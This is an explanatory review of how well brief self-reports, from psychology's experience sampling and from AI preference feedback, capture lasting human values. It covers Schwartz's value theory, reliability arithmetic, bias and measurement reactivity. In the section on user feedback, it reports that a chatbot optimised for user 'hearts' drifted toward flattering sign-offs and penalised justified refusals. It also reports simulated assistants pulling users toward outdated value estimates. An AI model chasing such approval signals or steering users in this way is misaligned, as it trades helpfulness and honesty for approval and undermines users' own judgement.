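# What repeated short self-reports can and cannot reveal about stable human values for AI training

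## What short self-reports measure, and how they reach AI training

A short self-report is a person's brief answer about their own feelings, activities or priorities, such as a rating on a phone screen. Psychologists collect such answers several times a day to study ordinary life. AI companies collect similarly quick judgements of chatbot answers and train their language models partly on them. Some researchers argue that an AI assistant should keep updating its estimate of a user's values for as long as the person uses it. That only works if many quick answers together reveal something lasting about a person, not just passing moods.

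### Values, preferences and states

A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important across situations. For example, a woman might say, if asked, that looking after her family matters more to her than almost anything else. At six in the evening she is finishing a spreadsheet for work and isn't thinking about her family. At eight she is cooking for her father as a way of caring for him. Her value state, which is how important a value is to her in what she is doing at a given moment, has gone from low to high. While she cooks, she asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken, gets two answers side by side and picks the shorter one. That choice expresses a preference, which is a ranking of particular options. It may partly reflect her values, or only that she is busy cooking.

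Values should last because they are abstract. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*, an overview of the theory of values that psychologists use most, defines them as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. Attitudes and norms usually concern a specific action or object, but values do not, so a change of situation is no reason for them to change. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) uses the term value trait for how important a value is to a person in general. By contrast, it treats a state as the joint product of that trait and cues in the situation. On this account, someone who values kindness is quick to notice occasions for it but may still go a whole afternoon without encountering one.

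Long-term studies partly support the expectation. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) gave 270 people in their twenties the same questionnaire three times, four years apart. They measured rank-order stability, the correlation between scores on two occasions, which is high when people who rated a value higher than their peers did still do so later. Across ten values, it averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. For the group as a whole, achievement became less important and power more important. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that the rank-order stability of values over three years was nearly as high as that of personality traits. "Lasting" therefore describes values that can still change, but slowly, over years.

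### Schwartz's theory and questionnaire

Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the body's needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. He sorts these values into four broader categories.

| Group | Basic values and their goals |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action); stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
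| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards); power (control over people and resources) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability); conformity (restraint of acts that upset others or break rules); tradition (respect for inherited customs) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself); universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) |
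| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism (pleasure for oneself) |

The values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other. Achievement sits beside power, for example, because pursuing personal success usually strengthens a person's social position too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Schwartz cites evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. He concedes that no test could prove the list complete, but researchers in 18 countries who added locally important items to the survey found no further basic value. Because the circle is continuous, he and his colleagues later divided it into 19 narrower values.

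A person can hold two opposed values but, according to the theory, cannot promote both in a single act, so they act on them at different times. A single momentary report therefore covers only part of the circle. The person's characteristic order of priorities shows only across many occasions, or in a questionnaire that doesn't ask about particular occasions.

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes such questionnaires. The latest version has 57 one-sentence portraits of a person, three for each of the 19 values, and nine in ten respondents finish within four to eight minutes. A portrait in this style reads "It is important to her to have a good time" (hedonism). Respondents rate how much the person is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Schwartz chose portraits so that people could recognise their values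 without putting them into abstract words. The items name no setting because the aim is to measure priorities that hold across settings.

### What a participant in experience sampling does

Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, means asking people short questions several times a day during their ordinary lives. In the study by Skimina and colleagues, 374 people in Poland, most of them young women, installed an app on their own phones. For seven days, the app sent seven prompts a day at random times between 9.30 a.m. and 9.30 p.m., at least an hour apart. Each prompt expired after 45 minutes.

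Each prompt led to 16 questions, shown one per screen. Participants first typed what they had been doing during the past 15 minutes, then marked whether they had chosen the activity or had it imposed on them. They then answered nine questions about values in random order, rating how important it had been to them during that activity to "enjoy yourself", "avoid danger", "help people you care about" and so on, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). The researchers left out tradition because they assumed that people seldom pursue it in everyday behaviour. Participants who completed all three waves of the wider project received a voucher worth about 20 dollars.

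A participant who answered every prompt would fill in this form 49 times. The 374 participants described 13,873 activities, about 37 each, so compliance (the share of prompts that people answer) was roughly three-quarters. Their answers are momentary reports, about the present or the last few minutes. In a separate study, the same researchers collected retrospective reports, which are given from memory. The 703 participants said how often in the past year they had washed dishes, read poetry or done any of about 200 other things.

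### How a brief judgement reaches a language model

The main route from human judgements into chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the standard recipe:

1. Developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on example answers until it responds to questions.
2. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person indicates which is better. From many such comparisons developers fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score and so predicts which answer people would choose.
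3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

People give brief judgements by comparing model outputs, and a reward model then takes their place. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this pattern at OpenAI with 40 contractors. Their reward-model dataset covered 33,000 prompts, and the final optimisation ran on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. They wrote that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not any broader set of human values. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. AI models supply much of the feedback that people once gave, though Lambert notes that the leading laboratories still guard their human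 preference data as a competitive advantage.

A common way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A wins 75% of the comparisons, the fitted gap between the scores is about 1.1. The gap is the same whether three-quarters of the annotators would choose A every time and the rest never would, or every annotator would choose A three times out of four. Pooled choices therefore can't show whether annotators consistently disagree with each other or are each inconsistent. Telling the two apart requires asking the same person the same question again.

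The judgement can be even briefer than a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages. When the team gave its predictions substantial weight in training, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, hearts rose by 28% in a live test. But the helpfulness and safety scores fell, and optimising too hard for hearts could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

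### One round of collection and a continuing one

In the simplest arrangement, developers collect a dataset of comparisons once and train on it. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this offline RLHF. In online RLHF, developers collect more comparisons as they go. Some repetition is already normal. Lambert describes a typical contract under which a data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches for six weeks, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could alternate indefinitely between collecting comparisons and optimising the model. Developers would go back to people because the changed model had produced new answers to judge.

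Continuous preference elicitation, which means collecting people's judgements repeatedly over time and updating an AI system from them, has a further motive: the people may have changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system fitted to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that revises its estimate of the user's values at each step:

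new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × current values.

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. When it is near zero, the estimate goes out of date. The simulated assistants also pull their users towards the stored estimate, so an outdated one can hold people to values that no longer suit their circumstances, which Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in. Updating quickly is difficult for a different reason. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that some changes in a person's answers should count and others should not, so a developer who sees a change must still decide which answers to follow. The simulated assistants also observe the user's current values directly, whereas a real assistant would have only reports.

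### What averaging can and cannot repair

A simple model of such a report has three parts:

report = person's lasting level + passing state + error.

The passing state is how far the value's importance to a person at that moment is above or below its lasting level, and the error covers slips, misreadings and guesses. V is the variance in lasting levels between people. W is the variance of a single person's reports around their own lasting level, including both state and error.

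Now average n reports from each person. The lasting level is the same in every report, so it survives intact. The departures from it partly cancel, and if they are independent of one another the variance of their average is W/n. The averages therefore vary across people by V + W/n, of which V is due to real differences in lasting level. The share of real differences is the reliability of the average:

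reliability = V / (V + W/n).

Reliability also equals the squared correlation between the averages and the true levels. If V = 1 and W = 2, each person's reports vary more over time than people differ from each other, and a single report has a reliability of 0.33. Averaging seven reports from one day raises it to 0.78, and averaging 49 from a week raises it to 0.96.

The same arithmetic applies to the updating rule when it uses reports instead of true values. After long use, an estimate with λ = 0.1 contains as much noise as a plain average of 19 reports, and its reliability is 0.90. With λ = 0.5, it contains as much noise as an average of three reports and its reliability is 0.60, so an assistant that adapts quickly will partly follow moods.

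Averaging does not reduce a bias that shifts a person's answers the same way every time, such as a habit of rating everything highly or a wish to appear kind. If this bias has variance 0.5 across people and is unrelated to the true level, the squared correlation between the average and the true level becomes V / (V + 0.5 + W/n).

| Reports averaged | Squared correlation with true level, no bias | With lasting bias of variance 0.5 |
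|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 49 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The figure cannot exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, however many reports researchers collect. The data would not show the problem, because the bias is as steady as the value. Two separate weeks of 49 biased reports would correlate at 0.97. The correlations that Vecchione and colleagues found over four years could also reflect steady bias. Researchers can correct for people who rate everything highly by subtracting each person's average rating across all values, as Skimina and colleagues did. But much of the bias from wanting to look kind would remain, because it affects some values more than others.

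The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but a bad week can affect every answer a person gives during it. If the errors in any two of a person's reports from the same week correlate at 0.2, the reliability of 49 reports drops from 0.96 to 0.70, and more prompts that week could not raise it above 0.71. The question must also keep the same meaning. If "important" implies more on Friday than it did on Monday, the average mixes two scales.

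Finally, whether an answer is missing must not depend on what it would have been. Suppose the woman in the example is with her father at two of her seven daily prompts, and would rate caring for family 4 at those two and 1 at the other five. Her true average is 1.9. If she leaves her phone in her coat whenever she is with him, the recorded average is 1.0, and another month of prompts would produce the same error.

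### The case for frequent short reports, and the case against

People forget less when asked about the past 15 minutes than when asked about the past year. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone et al., 2026) lists this among the method's main advantages, along with letting people answer in their everyday surroundings. Prompts at random times also cover many situations, which suits the study of values because they are defined by their importance across situations. A dense series of reports shows when a change happened and what came before it, while two questionnaires four years apart show only that scores differ.

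Hired annotators in AI training follow written guidelines, and Han and colleagues object that their judgements may not match what ordinary users want. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users themselves then gave. This is good evidence that developers can predict a brief reaction, but much weaker evidence that the reaction expresses a value. Han and colleagues themselves say that their score mainly captures a positive tone.

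One objection is that an answer may not reflect any lasting view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people asked to judge AI outputs sometimes answer without having a view (a non-attitude) or build a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind (a constructed preference). If nobody has a view, V and the reliability are both zero, however many reports are collected. Constructed preferences still carry some information about what a person weighs, and answers from varied settings may reveal more of it. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that people's preferences are probably stable where one answer is clearly better than another. They worry about contested matters such as harm and political neutrality, where developers most need to know people's values.

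Asking people a question may also change what the question measures, an effect called measurement reactivity. Some health programmes use this effect by having people record their physical activity so that they will move more. A person who answers 49 times in a week how important it was to help others might start to help more, or might only start to say that they do. Stone stresses that researchers can rarely tell real change from changed reporting, because few inner states have an objective measure to compare reports with. Lambert lists a version of this problem as an open question for RLHF, asking how much repetitive labelling changes labellers' own preferences.

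Missing responses are the remaining difficulty, and they affect chatbot feedback far more than paid research. The Polish participants answered about three prompts in four, while Meta's users gave a heart to only about one message in 1,000. Meta counted every other message as a zero in the training data, whether the user disliked it, was indifferent or never uses hearts. Hearts were concentrated in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at a friendly goodbye. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even justified ones, so the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

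## Rating the values behind everyday acts for a week

The Polish study is the most direct test of whether momentary reports reveal lasting values. Its 374 participants completed Schwartz's value questionnaire before their week of prompts, so researchers can compare a value measured as a trait with the same value measured as a state. Participants described 13,873 acts. They marked 9,592 as their own choice and 4,254 as imposed by another person or by circumstances, and left 27 unmarked.

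### Chosen and imposed acts

Schwartz explains the circular arrangement of values in his theory by claiming that a single act can serve neighbouring values but not opposite ones. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2018) were the first to test this explanation directly, in *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*.

If the explanation is right, the correlations between value ratings across acts should follow the circle. When a participant rates being better than others highly, he should also tend to rate gaining an advantage for himself highly, since achievement and power are neighbours. He should tend to give a low rating to helping people he cares about, which lies on the other side of the circle. Correlations for other pairs should fall in between, depending on their distance around the circle.

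As the researchers had predicted, the ratings of chosen acts followed this pattern but those of imposed acts did not. A likely reason is that people choose an activity for what it offers and give up what it doesn't. Someone who spends the evening on a computer game gets fun and perhaps a win, but doesn't get to cook for her father. When a manager sets the task, the goals come with it. An employee at a compulsory training day may need to please her boss, outdo her colleagues and help a newcomer, a combination of goals she would never have chosen herself. Her ratings then reflect the demands of the day more than her own priorities.

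The comparison is fairly convincing because the same people rated both kinds of act on the same scale, so a general habit of giving high or low ratings would have affected both. The result is also unlikely to be due to a small sample, since there were more than 4,000 imposed acts.

In their 2019 analysis of which activities go with which values, Skimina and colleagues dropped imposed acts, assuming that such acts don't reflect a person's true values. That assumption seems too strong for conformity, which partly means willingly doing what others require. Leaving out imposed acts removes many of the occasions when people act on it. The researchers also removed a few unusable answers, including 97 in which a participant had rated all nine values as very important. That left 369 people with about 26 chosen acts each, but the number ranged from 1 to 45, so some participants had almost no ratings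 to average after a week of prompts.

### How far the activity decides the answer

Skimina and colleagues then picked out the acts with unusually high ratings, which for most values meant more than two standard deviations above that value's average. The table shows which values received the largest shares of these high ratings in seven common activities.

| Activity | Goals with the largest shares of high ratings |
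|---|---|
| Watching television | Enjoying oneself (49%); something new or exciting (16%) |
| Preparing for classes alone | Being better than others (43%); helping a stranger (14%) |
| Travelling in a vehicle | Avoiding danger (44%); helping a stranger (14%) |
| Physical activity | Being better than others (20%); gaining an advantage (18%); enjoying oneself (15%) |
| Cooking | Helping people one cares about (27%); gaining an advantage (18%) |
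| Sleeping | Gaining an advantage (49%); enjoying oneself (18%) |
| Working | Helping a stranger (36%); doing what someone else expected (21%) |

Most of this makes sense, and it suggests that a momentary rating depends heavily on the activity. A person who commutes for two hours a day will probably report more concern about danger than someone who works at home, even if both value security equally in general.

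The rows for sleeping and working are odd. The researchers meant "gain some advantage for yourself" to measure power through control of resources, but participants apparently took it to mean anything that benefited them. They also seem to have seen helping a stranger partly as doing what others expected. Across the common activities, the shares for these two goals correlated at 0.68. Two of the nine questions therefore failed to measure the intended values, and asking them 49 times would not have fixed that.

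Even when people understand the question correctly, they may rate a value highly either because it led them to the activity or because the activity brought it to mind. In the researchers' separate study of the past year's activities, people who valued tradition prayed more often, while people who valued caring for those close to them did not. Yet participants who were praying when the prompt arrived often rated care for loved ones highly. Skimina and colleagues suggest that prayer makes people think of their families, whatever their reason for going to church.

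### Two rankings of the same values

The typical order of importance of values in daily acts differed substantially from the order in the questionnaire. Skimina and colleagues concluded in 2018 that a value's importance at a given moment depends more on the situation than on how the person ranks values in general.

Daily ratings can rank values differently from a questionnaire and still preserve the differences between people. Suppose everyone rates enjoyment a point higher in daily acts than in the questionnaire, and concern for strangers a point lower. The order of the two values may change for everyone, but the same people still come out as caring most about strangers. A developer could therefore still use the daily ratings to learn how one user differs from another, but could get the wrong answer about which value a user would put first in a conflict.

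The questions may explain part of the gap, because only those in the app referred to a particular activity. Opportunity also matters. Helping a stranger was the goal that participants least often rated as very important, and it requires a stranger who needs help.

The questionnaire predicts some of what people do. In the study of the past year, most correlations between a value and a single activity were weak, but tradition correlated at 0.34 with praying and at 0.37 with following religious programmes on radio or television. When the researchers combined the ten activities most closely related to each value, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45. These combined figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the ten activities from the same data. For the week of prompts, Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical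 structure*, found that values predicted behaviour only weakly, with smaller effects than in the study of the past year. The contrast between openness to change and conservation predicted daily activities best, and people who gave more weight to the welfare of others did more housework in both studies.

### A stable structure and a stable person

A single week can't show whether people's reports stay the same over time. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, therefore combined the questionnaire with a week of experience sampling three times, five to seven weeks apart. The three samples partly overlapped and included 449, 293 and 218 people.

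Skimina and colleagues looked for Schwartz's circle both across people and within each person. Across people, researchers can check whether those who value achievement more also value power more. Within one person, they can check whether achievement and power become more important in the same acts. Applying both approaches to traits and to states gives four structures, all of which were stable across the three waves and matched the circle to some degree. Skimina and colleagues regard the pattern of states within a person as the most accurate test of the circle.

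The structure of a group's values can stay the same even if every member's priorities change. For example, half the members might rate achievement and power high and caring for others low, while the other half do the opposite. If every member switched sides six weeks later, achievement would still correlate positively with power and negatively with caring, so the structure would be identical. The three-wave result therefore supports the theory of how values relate to each other, but it doesn't show that a person's answers in March still describe their values in May.

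The relevant evidence for that is rank-order stability, which was fairly high for value questionnaires in the long-term study by Vecchione and colleagues. Averages of momentary reports can also be stable, at least in personality research and over shorter periods. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* gives correlations above 0.9 between people's average experiences in one week and in another for traits such as extraversion. It also found that behaviour varied more within each person than experiences did.

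How well life is going affects both kinds of measure. According to EJP Blog's *Happiness may shape what we value* (2025), students who started university with higher life satisfaction or self-esteem later gave more importance to values such as openness to new experiences or personal achievement. Values predicted later well-being only once, among students in Hong Kong, and the patterns varied between regions. *Value fulfillment and well-being* reports a similar pattern from day to day, in which people who reported more positive well-being were better able to fulfil their achievement, stimulation and self-direction values the next day. A report about the past 15 minutes can easily mix being able to act on a value with caring about it, so a good week may raise the ratings of several values at once.

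### A trait as a distribution of states

The distinction between value traits and value states comes from personality research. The psychologist William Fleeson had students report their behaviour five times a day for two to three weeks. He found that each student's behaviour varied widely, while the differences between students' averages were fairly stable. His Whole Trait Theory describes a trait as a distribution of states, which have the same emotional, behavioural and mental content as the trait but last a shorter time.

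Two people might rate their extraversion many times on a scale from 1 to 7. One person's ratings centre on 5 and the other's on 3, but both sometimes report a 2 and sometimes a 6. On Fleeson's account, the first person is more extraverted because her distribution is centred higher. The spread of her ratings is also part of her personality, whereas in the simple averaging model it only makes her typical level harder to estimate.

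Skimina and colleagues offer a similar account of values. They also suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that the value state produced by trait and situation motivates behaviour. For example, two drivers on the same icy road would both become concerned about safety, but the one who generally values security more would become more concerned and drive more carefully.

Much of the variation lies within people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that only 18% to 33% of the variance in states of the Big Five personality traits lies between people. *How Stable, Really?* summarises experience-sampling studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which people's trait scores still predicted their usual level of the matching behaviour. For value states, Skimina also found more variation within people than between them.

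These shares differ between studies. Among older adults, between 54% and 67% of the variance in experiences related to personality lay between people, far more than in the Big Five figures above. The difference may come from the participants' age or from the questions they were asked. Some of the spread in a person's ratings may also come from how they use rating scales, since anyone who prefers the ends of a scale would look more changeable than they are. *Assessing Validity and Bias of Within-Person Variability in Affect and Personality* followed 399 people for seven days and compared the spread of their repeated ratings with how variable they said they were. The two measures agreed too poorly to be interchangeable.

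When a large share of the variation in reports is within each person, a single report is a weak measure of that person, but an average of many reports can still be reliable. If value states resemble Big Five states, the average of 37 reports per person would have a reliability of 0.89 to 0.95 under the averaging formula, provided the reports' errors are independent. It is harder to establish whether the average measures what it is meant to measure.

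### Averages against one questionnaire

If an average of states and a questionnaire measure the same trait, they should correlate highly across people. *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?* found correlations of 0.39 to 0.64 for personality, so the two measures shared 15% to 41% of their variance.

Random error explains some of the shortfall. In the Polish study of the past year, internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, averaged 0.74 for the value questionnaire's three-item scales. If a scale that reliable and an average with a reliability of 0.89 to 0.95 measured exactly the same thing, they would correlate at about 0.81 to 0.84, the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Errors of this size would not lower the correlation to 0.64, let alone 0.39.

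The gap between people's trait scores and their average states may be informative. *Is a Trait Really the Mean of States?* found that it predicted their feelings, in line with self-discrepancy theory, which links emotional distress to gaps between how people see themselves and how they want or ought to be. The correlation between trait scores and average states can also be much lower. Among the 74 participants in *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, it was 0.44 for conscientiousness and 0.18 for agreeableness. The sample was small, and the averages included weeks in which the experimenters were trying to change people's behaviour, so these figures are only rough guides.

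A low correlation can't show which measure describes the person better. That requires a third source of information. In two samples, Finnigan and Vazire (2018) compared each participant's questionnaire and the average of their momentary reports with reports from people who knew them. The average tended to agree with the acquaintances' reports, but less closely than the questionnaire did. Once the researchers controlled for the questionnaire, the average no longer significantly predicted the acquaintances' reports.

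An invented example shows how a measure that has predictive value on its own can add almost nothing to another measure. Suppose the acquaintances' descriptions correlate at 0.50 with the questionnaire and at 0.35 with the average state, and the two self-reports correlate at 0.60 with each other. The questionnaire alone explains 25.0% of the variance in the descriptions. Adding the average raises this only to 25.4%, because the questionnaire already contains nearly everything in the average that helps predict the descriptions.

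Breil and colleagues (2022) repeated the test across five studies and 806 people. Some studies prompted participants at set or varying times, and others asked for reports after particular events. Average self-reported states did not improve the prediction in any of them. In one study, peers also reported the participants' momentary states, and the averages of those reports did improve the prediction. The number of reports mattered less than who gave them. A person who overestimates her own patience can do so in all 49 answers. Finnigan and Vazire suspected this problem, writing that averaged states may contain more self-bias than researchers commonly believe.

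The test arguably favours questionnaires. Participants and acquaintances both gave general descriptions, which may have matched because both drew on the participant's reputation. Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021), in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, found agreement of 0.63 to 0.72 between self-reports and acquaintances' reports on four of the Big Five, which leaves little room for improvement.

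Actual behaviour is a fairer test. In *Predicting More Behavior More of the Time*, researchers observed 88 people in a laboratory a year after collecting the other measures, and assessed their warmth, expressiveness, self-confidence and nervousness. Here too, averages of self-reported states rarely improved on the predictions from a single questionnaire, while states reported by peers did. A study of 88 people could easily miss a small contribution, but chance is a less likely explanation because the tests based on acquaintances agreed.

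Averages of momentary reports have some value. *Psychometric evaluation of a Big Five personality state scale* examined daily ratings from 1,041 people and found that they related to other measures much as established questionnaires did, although some scales had low reliability. But a week of prompts seems to add little to a questionnaire that takes a few minutes if researchers want to know how one person differs from others. Prompts are worth the effort when researchers want to know what changes within a person, and in which situations.

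### Self-reports against recordings

Peers can report only what they see. *Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (Sun and Vazire, 2019) used audio recordings to check momentary reports more closely. Participants wore a small recorder and rated their own personality states four times a day for a week. Observers then listened to the recordings and rated the same states. The analysis covered 2,938 observations from 248 people.

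*Most of us have some insight into our personality traits* (Singal, 2018) describes the procedure from an earlier version of the paper. The recorder saved 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes between 7 a.m. and 2 a.m. Participants could erase anything private, but they removed only 99 files and left more than 150,000. More than a hundred research assistants then rated the recordings.

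People's ratings of their own extraversion and conscientiousness rose and fell with the observers' ratings. Evidence of this self-insight was weaker for agreeableness. People may not notice when they are being rude, or short sound clips, without faces or gestures, may have given the observers too little to judge by. Sun and Vazire favoured the first explanation because other people can observe warmth and rudeness directly. They also found less agreement for neuroticism but attributed it to the recordings, since worry is often silent.

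*Filling gaps in the nomological networks* (2024) found a different pattern in momentary reports of social behaviour. Participants and people who knew them agreed moderately to strongly about affiliation (roughly, how friendly a person is) but did not agree about dominance. This makes it hard to conclude that people are generally blind to their own kindness. It also confirms that the accuracy of a momentary report depends on the trait, so accurate reports of one trait don't show that reports of others are accurate.

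### Where values differ from personality

Sun and Vazire's result concerns agreeableness, the trait closest to benevolence, but it doesn't necessarily undermine reports about caring for others. The woman who is short with her father while cooking for him may be right that his welfare matters to her, even if she is wrong about her tone. An observer with a perfect recording could correct her on the tone but would have much less authority on what mattered to her. Because observers have less authority on values, the failure of averages to predict acquaintances' descriptions counts less against reports of values than against reports of personality, but errors in value reports are also harder to detect.

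A second difference is that averaging suits a trait such as extraversion better than it suits a value, because being extraverted largely means often behaving that way. A person can care about justice without thinking about it most of the day, so an average of her value states mixes how much she cares about something with how often she had a reason to act on it that week.

Skimina and colleagues also note that their method drew attention to the values behind an act and missed those the person had overridden. If the woman stays late at work and misses dinner with her father, she may report that achievement was very important and that caring for others was not. The report doesn't show that she hesitated for half an hour, which someone trying to predict how she will resolve her next conflict between work and family would want to know.

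### Values that an ordinary week doesn't test

Some values, such as courage in danger, matter only on rare occasions. None of the nine questions in the Polish study measured courage. The closest was about avoiding danger, which participants mostly associated with travelling, exercise and work.

Adding a question about courage would hardly have helped. Seven prompts, each about the past 15 minutes, cover 105 of the 720 minutes between 9.30 a.m. and 9.30 p.m., or about 15%. Participants answered roughly three-quarters of prompts, so a brief event in that period had about an 11% chance of being recorded. If each person faced one serious danger a year, always between those hours, about seven such events would occur among 374 people in a week, and the study would record fewer than one on average. This estimate is optimistic, because someone in danger is unlikely to stop and answer a phone.

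If a prompt did catch the event, averaging would hide it. A participant who rated courage 4 in that report and 1 in the other 48 would average 1.06. An equally brave participant with a quiet week would average 1.00, the same as a coward.

The same problem affects less dramatic values. Skimina and colleagues left tradition out of the prompts because they considered it too rare, but in their study of behavior over the past year, it was among the values most clearly linked to what people did. A value that rarely comes up in a random sample of moments can still shape what people do at weddings, funerals and religious holidays.

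Researchers can instead ask for a report whenever a relevant event occurs, which works for conversations but not for emergencies such as building fires. *Standardized State Assessment* describes another approach, in which people report the states they would have in hypothetical situations. Researchers could ask everyone about the same danger, so that people who rarely face danger would no longer appear to lack courage just because of their circumstances. But the answers would be predictions, and people who have never been in serious danger have little experience to base them on.

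## Whether frequent questions change the answers

An average of 49 reports describes a person well only if the last report measures the same thing as the first. It may not, because answering questions repeatedly can change the answers, an effect called measurement reactivity. Stone distinguishes several forms of reactivity, which have very different consequences for learning a person's values.

Suppose the woman who cooks for her father rates helping people she cares about as 4 on the first Monday of a study and 3 on the second, although she spends both evenings the same way. She may now care less about helping, for instance if the repeated questions have made it feel like a duty. She may care as much as before but report it differently, perhaps because giving herself a 4 every evening has begun to feel like boasting. She may understand the question differently, if she first counted any kindness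 as help and now counts only going out of her way. Or she may use the scale differently. If she sat up with her father in hospital at the weekend, she may now keep 4 for nights like that.

In all four cases the researcher sees only a fall from 4 to 3. Evidence that a question's meaning can change comes from a 1996 study of an anxiety questionnaire by Knowles and colleagues. According to Stone, people learned what the questionnaire was about as they answered it, and set a higher standard for calling themselves anxious in later answers. Stone's example of a change in scale use is childbirth, after which a woman may rate an ordinary pain lower than she once did.

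### Two weeks of questions about mood

*A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method* (Eisele, Vachon and colleagues, 2023) looked for such changes among students in Belgium who had never taken part in experience sampling. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a form with 30 or 60 questions and to three, six or nine prompts a day for 14 days. The questions always came in the same order and covered moods, rumination and awareness of one's own emotions. Students had 90 seconds to react to each prompt, and they answered 81% of the prompts. The researchers analysed data from 151 students and interviewed 50 of them afterwards.

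The researchers reasoned that a whole group's moods should not drift in one direction unless something affects everyone. They started equal numbers from each condition on each weekday, so that differences between weekdays would not look like a trend. But every student received prompts, so a drift could still come from something other than the prompts, such as approaching exams.

| Measure | First day | Last day | Change |
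|---|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 4.4 seconds | 3.4 seconds | −23% |
| Awareness of emotions (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 3.49 | −7% |
| Positive mood (1 to 7) | 4.74 | 4.63 | −2% |
| Variance of a person's positive mood ratings | | | −26% |
| Variance of a person's emotional clarity ratings | | | −10% |

These are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Average negative mood, rumination and emotional clarity (how easily people could say what they felt) did not change detectably. The fall in positive mood of about a tenth of a point would hardly matter for most purposes. The fall in variance matters more. Each student's ratings became more alike from one prompt to the next, for every mood and emotion the researchers analysed.

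Eisele and colleagues consider two explanations. Students may have learned to use the scale better, relying less on its ends, or they may have tired of the questions and answered with less thought. If they answered with less thought, their reported mood should also have depended less on recent events as the study went on. The researchers found that positive mood did become less closely related to how pleasant recent events had been, but they found no such change for negative mood. In the interviews, 28 of the 50 students said they answered more by habit. One said that the answers had become "a bit automatic" because the student knew roughly what the usual response was.

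This complicates the averaging argument. If the variance of each person's reports fell by 26%, the reliability of a single report in the earlier example would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. The increase would be the same whether people had learned to rate themselves more precisely or had settled into a usual answer. A developer who sees a user's reports become more consistent over several weeks therefore can't assume that they have become more accurate.

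The interview answers also conflicted with the ratings. Of the 50 students, 32 said that taking part had made them more aware of their emotions, but the momentary ratings of awareness fell. The ratings did not rise even among those 32. Awareness may have risen with the first few prompts, then returned to normal as the prompts became routine. Alternatively, students may have remembered one or two striking moments of insight and described the whole fortnight based on those. Forty students said they had not changed their behaviour or routine. One student had put off swimming until the following week to avoid missing a prompt.

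### Three, six or nine times a day

More questions did not consistently produce larger changes in Eisele and colleagues' study, although they usually should if the questions themselves cause the changes. Prompting students more often made no detectable difference to the trend in their average mood, rumination, clarity or awareness. It did affect how quickly their ratings became more alike, but not in a consistent order. For negative mood and awareness, variance fell most among students prompted six times a day and less among those prompted three or nine times. Longer forms also gave mixed results. Each of the six combinations of length and frequency had only about 25 students, and the researchers warn that their study could easily have missed real differences.

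Researchers in Germany prompted 313 students either three or nine times a day for a week. They expected emotional clarity to grow faster in the group prompted more often. Clarity grew by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, but by similar amounts in both groups. About 65% of participants gained clarity and 35% lost it. Average mood did not change, and people's skill at managing their moods did not predict whose mood would improve.

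The Belgian study may have been too small to detect such a small gain in clarity. The German measure was based on how easy participants said it had been to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating. Both could improve with practice at using the scale, even if people understood their feelings no better.

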